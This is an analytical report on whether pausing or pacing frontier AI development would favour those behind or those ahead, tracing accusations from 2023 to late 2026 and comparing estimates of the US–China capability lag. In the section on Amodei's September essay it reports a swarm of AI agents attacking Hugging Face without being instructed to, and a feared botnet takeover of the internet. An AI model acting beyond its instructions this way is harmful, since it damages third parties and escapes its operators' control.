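# Would an AI halt help those behind or those ahead? Testing the catch-up and lock-in accusations

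## What the two accusations claim

Proposals to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) face two opposite accusations. The catch-up accusation is that a slowdown would let those behind close the gap, while the lock-in accusation is that it would protect the position of those ahead. Critics sometimes mean that a slowdown would have these effects, and sometimes that the people asking for it want them.

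In September 2026 a single proposal drew both accusations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the rate at which their models improve, so that safety work can keep up. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the lock-in accusation when he warned of a bid for regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Leavy (2026) made the catch-up accusation in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British outlet UnHerd. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the American Washington Free Beacon, agreed with Sacks but also argued that the plan would give up the American lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts in the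 state-run newspaper Global Times who saw the plan as a way to contain China.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei expects the companies to keep their commercial advantage, and the United States its lead, under a coordinated slowdown. That reassures anyone who fears that rivals will catch up, but anyone who suspects a lock-in would expect someone in the lead to say it.

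### Terms

A *halt* here means any agreed or imposed restraint on AI development, from a full stop to a slower pace. The strictest form is the immediate, indefinite, international moratorium that the machine-learning researcher David Krueger called for in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. *Pacing* is the milder kind, in which AI development continues below its maximum speed. A law that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, as Amodei proposed in November 2026, would be pacing because other work could continue during the wait. Amodei distinguishes the two terms, insisting that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, but his proposal is a halt in the broad sense used here.

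The *leader* is the party ahead in a given contest, and the *laggard* is the party behind. Between states, the United States is the leader and China is the laggard. One party can be on both sides, as when a Californian start-up is a laggard among companies but belongs to the leading state. Much of the confusion about who gains from a halt comes from this overlap.

The *lead* is the distance between leader and laggard, in months unless the text names another unit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the American lead at about six to seven months. Leads between companies are shorter. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because, he wrote, the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

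*Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, study and run AI models. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) described developers gathering AI chips in the hundreds of thousands, and soon in the millions. Chinese companies have less compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes this to American export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and less capital. Chinese engineers have tried to make up the difference with more efficient methods.

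*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* summarises a paper in which Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have used thousands of fake accounts to collect the answers of American models and reproduce their abilities. Distillation ties the laggard's speed to the leader's, because a developer that learns from a rival's newest model has less to learn from when the rival slows down.

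### Where a halt can act

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is developed in several stages, which overlap in practice, and a halt can apply at any of them. The developer first assembles compute and data, then pretrains the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behaviour that earns a reward is strengthened. Staff and outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and for behaviour that nobody asked for. The developer may use the model internally, including for research into its successor, and at some point releases it, either as a service to customers or as open weights, which are files that anyone can download and modify.

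Anthropic held back at most of these points in the autumn of 2026. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later models. OpenAI, its main American rival, had earlier paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to The Indian Express.

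These were voluntary steps, and a law could go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists proposals that Amodei published in November, including compulsory risk assessments before a company trains a model or deploys it internally, and independent tests with government authority to block a model that fails. A government could also limit the compute used for training. Neither approach has to affect models already on sale. Luisa Rodriguez says in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would go on using today's chatbots.

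Both accusations depend on which stage of AI development a halt restricts. A limit on compute slows the growth of the leader's capabilities. A release delay alone lets the leader keep building and hold its stronger model in-house, while laggards lose access to outputs they could have learned from. ChinaTalk therefore does not count release delays as pacing, and considers them likely to sustain or even widen the American lead. The leader does lose commercial ground during a delay, even if it keeps its technical lead, because customers cannot buy a model that stays in-house.

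### Two contests, four accusations

We can't say whether a halt would help those behind or those ahead until we specify which competition we mean. Companies compete with other companies, and states compete with other states. Each competition has its own catch-up accusation and its own lock-in accusation, so there are four accusations in total.

| Contest | Catch-up accusation | Lock-in accusation |
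|---|---|---|
| Between companies | The leading companies slow down and trailing companies use the time to match them | Rules that only large companies can afford, or limits that the leaders agree among themselves, keep smaller rivals out |
| Between states | The United States slows down, China does not, and the American lead shrinks or disappears | A slowdown, together with controls on chips and distillation, keeps China in second place |

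Sacks's complaint is about lock-in between companies. In the post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, he describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a "duopoly" that wants relief from antitrust law to form a cartel, and wants evaluators to police competitors who are not even at the frontier. Founders of smaller companies make a similar complaint. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's November proposals, arguing that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Safety rules could plausibly favor large companies, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size and so is a heavier burden on small ones. It is less clear how far this applies to a rule that covers only the most expensive models, since few small companies train them.

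The accusation of wanting to catch up with other companies was weaker against Amodei, because he was not behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" when its chief executive asked for a slower one. But people inside the companies commonly fear that rivals will catch up. 80,000 Hours explains that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. When Anthropic was holding back in November, Google had released four new frontier models in about a month.

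Between states, catch-up is the usual American objection. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that a moratorium would lose the country its competitive edge over China. Anthropic also wants to protect the lead, and in *2028 AI leadership* it urges democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). From the other side, the same concern with the lead looks like lock-in. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, suspects that American companies want their rivals to slow down because staying ahead has become harder, and that none of them intends to slow down itself.

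A critic can make two of these charges at once without contradiction. In August 2026 Sacks said of a proposed federal body that would test models before release: "China's gonna win if we do this. And it will become pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). His first sentence is about catch-up between states, and his second is about lock-in between companies. One rule can cause both, as some invented numbers show.

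Suppose an American company, A, leads an American start-up, B, by twelve months and a Chinese developer, C, by seven. Congress then requires every American developer to pass safety tests before it trains its next model. A already employs the lawyers and engineers it needs for this and loses two months, while B has to find them and loses five. The law does not apply to C, which loses no time. A now leads B by fifteen months and C by only five. The rule has protected the largest American company from a start-up and reduced the United States' lead over China.

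The result depends on whether C is assumed to have been learning from A's models. If it has, C slows down too, and the American lead shrinks by less than two months. The result also depends on the design of the halt. A ceiling on only the two largest American companies, combined with tighter chip controls on China, could let smaller American companies catch up and still hold China back.

The two accusations conflict when they concern the same contest. One halt cannot both widen and narrow the American lead over China, at least by the same measure, over the same period and against the same baseline (what would have happened to the lead without the halt). But Leavy and the experts in Global Times can each be partly right, because they are looking at different parts of one package. Amodei wants American companies to slow down, which could narrow the lead. He also wants Washington to tighten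 chip export controls and crack down on distillation, which could widen it. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express argues that he never resolves this tension. Whether the package helps China or holds it back depends on the sizes of the two effects, which neither accusation gives.

### Motive, effect and merit

Most statements of either accusation combine three questions: what the person calling for a halt wants, what the halt would do, and whether it is justified. Answering one settles less about the others than the accusers tend to assume.

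People who call for a halt can misjudge its effects, whether they are sincere or scheming. A sincere caller can propose a rule that unintentionally hands the market to his own company. A selfish motive also need not be a wish to gain on rivals. Sacks wrote that the reasons for slowing down were not "purely altruistic", because a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to product-liability claims and because customers prefer reliable models to unruly ones. Those commercial motives would give a company cause to slow down even if its position relative to everyone else stayed the same.

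The companies' motives are also a separate question from the merits of what they propose, as Sacks's own post shows. He doubted their motives, yet told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He would conclude they were seeking regulatory capture if they demanded regulation without slowing down by themselves. Karpf, conversely, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still does not want the industry to police itself.

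Whether a halt is a good idea depends on claims about danger. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three such claims in an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. Only the third depends on who would gain from a slowdown, because if the lead passed to a less careful developer, the loss of safety would count against slowing down.

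This report therefore examines the effect of a halt before motive and merit. Outsiders cannot observe what a chief executive or a government wants, and when they infer it from who would benefit, they are already assuming what the halt would do. That assumption can be checked, at least roughly. The effect depends on how long the lead is, what the halt stops, whom it binds, and how much of the laggard's progress comes from following the leader.

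## Who has accused whom since 2023

Both accusations are older than Amodei's essay. The catch-up accusation dates from the first public campaign for a pause, in the spring of 2023, and the lock-in accusation from a debate about licensing later that year. Critics have since repeated both against one proposal after another, even when the proposals had little in common.

### The six-month pause of 2023

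In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the important developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the signatories. During the pause, developers could still have trained systems up to GPT-4's level and sold their existing models.

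The objection about China came within days. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with industry funding, published *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023), which quotes Daniel Castro, director of its Center for Data Innovation. Castro opposed "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage", and wanted the United States and its allies to continue every branch of AI research.

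Castro's claim was about the pause's effect. He did not suggest that the signatories wanted China to gain, or estimate how far a Chinese developer could get in six months. Although the signatories could reply that they had asked every important developer to pause, including those in China, the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese laboratory had reached that level, so a Chinese company could have complied fully and still gained on OpenAI.

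Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered the China objection by calling the contest a suicide race instead of an arms race. He argued that if nobody can control the result, it makes no difference who builds it first. His reply is about danger and doesn't address Castro's point about relative position.

OpenAI made the other catch-up accusation, the one about companies, against Musk. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had quietly incorporated a rival, xAI, in March 2023, days before he backed the pause. Its lawyers wrote that the effect of the pause would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". Musk did not announce xAI until July, and OpenAI alleged he had spent the months in between recruiting researchers for it.

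OpenAI's filing is one side's case in a bitter lawsuit. Its sentence about the pause describes an effect, and readers have to infer the motive from the surrounding paragraphs, where OpenAI accuses Musk of a campaign to "take down OpenAI and clear the field for himself". If OpenAI has the dates right, Musk had an undisclosed commercial interest when he signed. It is more doubtful that six months would have been enough for xAI to catch up. When xAI presented its first model that November, it ranked the model behind GPT-4. Google and Anthropic were much closer to OpenAI and stood to gain more from a pause, yet neither Amodei nor Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the letter.

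When Musk launched xAI, he said that he would still pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not look realistic, so he would try to build it well himself. That would explain why he called for a pause in March and started competing in July. But he had already incorporated the company when he signed the call for a pause, so either he doubted from the start that a pause would happen or he wanted a company in any case. None of this applies to Bengio or Russell, who had no rival company to protect.

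### Regulatory capture, 2023 to 2025

The lock-in accusation emerged later in 2023, and its first targets had not asked for a pause. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. He also said he did not want the rules to hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects.

In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying for regulatory capture of the AI industry, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Both men then signed a statement in defence of open models organised by the software maker Mozilla. Its signatories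 rejected the idea that only tight, proprietary control could keep society safe from AI.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He said he wanted governments to start working on the risks early rather than wait until something dangerous was imminent.

LeCun had his own interest in the matter, because Meta was releasing its models as open weights and a licence requirement for powerful models could have made that difficult or impossible. The argument from self-interest therefore applied to him as much as to the people he accused. His prediction may still be right, because it depends on what a licence would cost and who could afford one.

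The accusation later came from inside the government. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published an essay about his fear of AI systems that their own makers do not fully understand. Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

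Clark said he found the attack perplexing. In a longer answer published a week later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it doesn't help a rival that has passed the threshold and still has far fewer lawyers than Anthropic. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It doesn't restrict what they train, so it was not a halt. Sacks accused Anthropic of capture eleven months before Amodei called for slower progress. His defenders can say that he saw the plan coming, and a sceptic can say that he would have made the charge whatever Anthropic asked for.

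### The employees' statement of July 2026

The next call came on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier", whose claims Fist and Khan later analysed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

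The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Experts told her that no company wants to slow down alone, so the companies want someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

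The old objection about China applied here too, and the signatories answered it with the word "international". Some experts suggested a deal like nuclear arms agreements, with mutual limits and verification.

Neither accusation about companies fits this list of signatories very well. Meta was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its chief scientist would have had little reason to sign a scheme to lock in their lead, and Amodei and Pachocki would have had little reason to sign one that helped Meta catch up. But the statement wasn't binding, so they risked little by signing it, and those ahead and those behind could both support it while hoping for different rules later.

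### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In September Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

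Only the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR, committed Anthropic to anything immediately. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their main use is to verify a company's promise to slow down, which rivals have little reason to believe without an independent check. Any limit on the rate of progress depended on other companies. For the third step, agreement with authoritarian states, he promised only to try "to the extent this is possible". He did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

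Amodei was aware of both accusations. He wrote that his past support for regulation had led people to accuse him of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. On catch-up, he told CBS News the next day that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to a Reuters report that Qi cites.

He also explained why he wanted in 2026 what he had not supported in 2023. He wrote that the earlier idea "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them for signs of future danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

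Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 and had drawn ahead by 2026, so its change of mind fits a wish to lock in a lead. Its earlier position fits self-interest less well, because a ceiling at GPT-4's level would have helped it catch up.

Amodei's call drew surprising support from his rivals. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Altman and Hassabis backed it, while Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, adds that Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Altman ran Anthropic's closest competitor, whereas Musk was behind, as he had been when he supported a slowdown in 2023. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed on 16 September that none of them had named a model that would arrive later as a result.

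### The American replies

Sacks replied on 13 September, in the post that Townhall reprints. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and claim that their lead is widening because their models help build the next ones. If so, he argued, they have little to fear from anyone except each other, so they can slow down without permission. He warned that demanding their preferred regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system".

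The weak point in this reply is that the two companies fear each other. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but the two leading competitors might need the antitrust relief he told them to stop asking for in order to make such an agreement.

His post is also hard to reconcile with his warning in August that China would win if a federal body tested models before release. If compulsory tests would make the United States lose the race, a voluntary slowdown by its two best developers should be dangerous too. He could answer that a federal body would bind every American company, while a voluntary slowdown would leave the others free to continue, but by his own account those others are not at the frontier. In September he mentioned China only to say that it was "very unlikely to join a global agreement" and that one had to take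 this into account.

Vice President JD Vance was vaguer. In a clip that Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed to him "a bit of a trojan horse". He did not say in the clip what hidden purpose he suspected. Mint's *JD Vance Warns AI Regulation Push Could Be A ‘Trojan Horse’* links the remark to competition with China, reporting that Vance accepted that AI carries risks but wanted to avoid rules that would weaken America's technological edge as that competition intensified.

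Trump rejected the slowdown. He told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he called the companies' warnings "a hoax" during a live telephone call with Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip designer Nvidia. He also asked on social media when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

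That question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, because rules that bankrupt the leading companies do not protect them. The two men could both be right only if they have different rules in mind, with strict ones ruining the leading companies and mild ones protecting them. The Straits Times also points out that three months earlier, in June, the administration had itself held back a leading American company. The administration used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

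On 15 September, Johnson objected that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. He said AI companies could instead regulate themselves and had "an obvious corporate responsibility" to make sure their products were safe. According to Qi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly wanted AI laboratories to answer for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

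Amodei, by contrast, expected the American lead to survive a coordinated slowdown. Alberto reached a similar conclusion, arguing that China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Alberto and Johnson disagree more about the size of the lead than about the effects of a slowdown.

### The Chinese position

The Chinese government also rejected the idea. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered a question about the American "slow down" talk by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. Alberto attributes a sharper phrase, "Cold War playbook", to President Xi Jinping, but does not say when or where Xi used it.

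The commentators Qi interviewed for Global Times made the lock-in accusation more directly. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, described the slowdown talk as a story that capital tells to protect its interests. He said it gave AI companies a face-saving excuse for not yet having gained an overwhelming advantage from their huge investments. He added that American companies and politicians see AI as the key to keeping their country's global dominance. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, saw zero-sum thinking in Americans' assumption that other countries would treat them as they would treat others.

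The experts held that the companies' wish to slow down and the government's refusal to do so both serve to contain China. If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, neither can be evidence that the United States is pursuing it. The complaint is more concrete about the chip controls and the action against distillation, which would hold Chinese developers back whatever pace American companies chose.

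Another Chinese statement from the same weekend could be mistaken for support for Amodei. On 13 September, the day after his essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and China's top intelligence official, published a long article on the dangers of AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. If Chen wanted slower development, the Chinese position would look very different.

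Chen's article does not support that reading. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, found that the article did not mention the American calls to slow down, and saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. Chen worried mostly about political rumours and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces, foreign espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, and faster legislation. He also wanted more research into chips and software, which would speed China up. In the translation Cowhig published as *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes AI as a strategic industry and calls for "a systemic leap" in the country's capabilities, with security as the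 minimum requirement.

Chen made his own lock-in accusation, but it was about export restrictions and proprietary models, not a halt. According to The Business Times, he feared that the leading AI powers would restrict technology on security grounds, "monopolise" the industry's standards and keep their own systems closed.

Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, wrote that the Chinese government sees AI as a threat to political, economic and social stability but still refuses to slow down. This gives some support to American critics, whose argument assumes that China would not join. It is weaker evidence about whether China would gain from an American slowdown, because a government would refuse to slow down both if it hoped to catch up and if it expected a trap.

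### October and November 2026

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments could not agree on its name. In their announcements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council kept to "AI". Both announcements give the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither covers the speed of development.

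Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. Such exchanges could make both countries safer without changing either one's position in the race.

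Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AsiaOne reported the main result under the headline *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had asked for cooperation to keep AI "under human control". The agreement restricts one use of AI, and both armies can observe it while their countries' companies train models as fast as they like.

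Neither government changed its position on the pace of development. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling the summit that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology. It contrasts this with Xi's remark in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced chips, and Bessent confirmed after the meeting that the United States would keep limiting their sale to China. The restrictions behind China's most concrete complaint therefore remained in force, but the slowdown by both states that was supposed to accompany them had become no more likely.

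American companies had moved on to arguing about details. Le Pogam, the start-up founder, objected to Amodei's November proposals much as LeCun and Ng had objected to licences three years earlier.

### The charges by contest

The table shows which contest each accusation concerns and whether the accuser was objecting to something other than a halt.

| Contest | Catch-up accusation | Lock-in accusation |
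|---|---|---|
| Between companies | OpenAI against Musk (2025, about the 2023 letter) | LeCun and Ng against leading AI companies (2023, about licensing and other regulation); Sacks against Anthropic (2025, about state laws); Sacks against Anthropic and OpenAI (2026); Vance, as a suspicion (2026); Le Pogam against Amodei's proposals (2026) |
| Between states | Castro (2023); Sacks (August 2026, about tests before release); Leavy, the Washington Free Beacon and Johnson (2026); Vance (2026, about regulation in general) | Ma and Li in Global Times (2026); Chen (2026, about technology controls) |

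Sacks, Vance and the Washington Free Beacon each make both the lock-in and the catch-up accusation, or agree with someone who does. All three hold that regulation would shelter the leading American companies from smaller ones and make the United States lose ground to China. Li also makes two charges, but both are about lock-in. He thinks the slowdown talk protects the companies' capital and their country's dominance.

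Those who warn that China would catch up are nearly always describing an effect of a halt. Castro did not doubt the sincerity of the people who signed the 2023 letter, and Johnson's objection would be just as strong if Amodei meant every word. The lock-in accusation is usually about motive. LeCun, Ng, Sacks and Ma all claimed to know why the companies were asking, and Vance suspected he knew. Evidence that someone calling for a halt is honest therefore weakens much of the case for lock-in, but it does not address the worry about China, which depends on the size of the American lead. Neither Castro nor Johnson gave a figure for that lead.

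## Measuring the lead that a halt would act on

Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as the American lead, because beyond that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Analysts also disagree on the unit, measuring the lead in months, in points on a test or an index of tests, in compute, or in revenue and users. In 2026 the results ranged from a gap of about 3 percent to a ratio of 50 to 1.

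### Months and points

The most quoted figure, an average Chinese lag of about seven months, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, on a scale where GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, gets 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and works out how long ago the best American model was only that good, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has ranged from four months to 14, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

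Developers release models at intervals, so a lag in months depends on which older model the analyst picks for comparison. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored slightly lower, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored slightly higher, so Moonshot was between five and eight months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit separate trend lines to Chinese and US releases and compare them.

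Epoch also found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. Much of the difference between this figure and the longer lag for Chinese models comes from the method. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that China almost halved the American lead, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. For the four-month figure, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and used a generous rule, counting an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

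Converting months into points gives a similar answer. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, or 1.25 points a month, so a seven-month lag is about 8.8 points and a four-month lag is 5. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That gap is more than six months of progress at 15 points a year, and almost seven at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024. The lag of open-weight models in early 2026 was therefore close to the older figure of seven months.

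A month of lead also represents a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. A seven-month lag now represents nearly twice the difference in ability it did before, so American models could pull further ahead in ability even if the lag in months stayed the same. A halt that slowed both sides equally would shrink the difference in ability without shortening the lag.

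### One model, three estimates

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026, trails the frontier vary with who does the testing. DeepSeek's own technical paper put it three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with closed models from four to seven months earlier. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

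AISI compared the models on hacking. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* describes tasks such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, along with longer attacks that the models had to carry out on their own. CAISI also tested software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, but cybersecurity was one of its weaker subjects, so AISI's narrower focus doesn't explain why it found a shorter lag. Private tests explain some of the difference between CAISI's result and DeepSeek's own. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests their developers haven't seen.

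The testers also disagreed about the trend. AISI had put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure China was catching up. CAISI thought the gap was widening. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda, pointed to the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where the gap had stayed roughly constant.

### Percentages and ceilings

Some of the smallest reported gaps are percentages. War on the Rocks cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 percent in 2023. Arena rates models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. These ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing the expected result of any comparison. The fall from 17 percent does show that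 Chinese models have gained ground with Arena's users, but a 2.7 percent gap does not mean that the best Chinese model is 97.3 percent as capable as the best American one.

Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by Inc. Russia, put the gap at about 3 percent in the autumn of 2026, down from 9 percent in May and about 15 percent earlier in the year. One reason was a new DeepSeek model that scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, less than 3 percent below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. The gap was much wider on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best Chinese model late in the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, 28 percent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

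A saturated test can show a small gap even when the real one is large. On a test with 100 questions, a leader that already answers 98 can gain only two more points, however much it improves, while the laggard can keep gaining on questions the leader already answers. Adding harder tests makes the gap visible again, but part of any change in the gap then comes from the new tests. Artificial Analysis had revised its index shortly before those late-2026 scores, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the 18-point gap may come from that revision.

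The lag in months moved much less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the long-run average. It also reports that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. Chinese developers may find ways round both.

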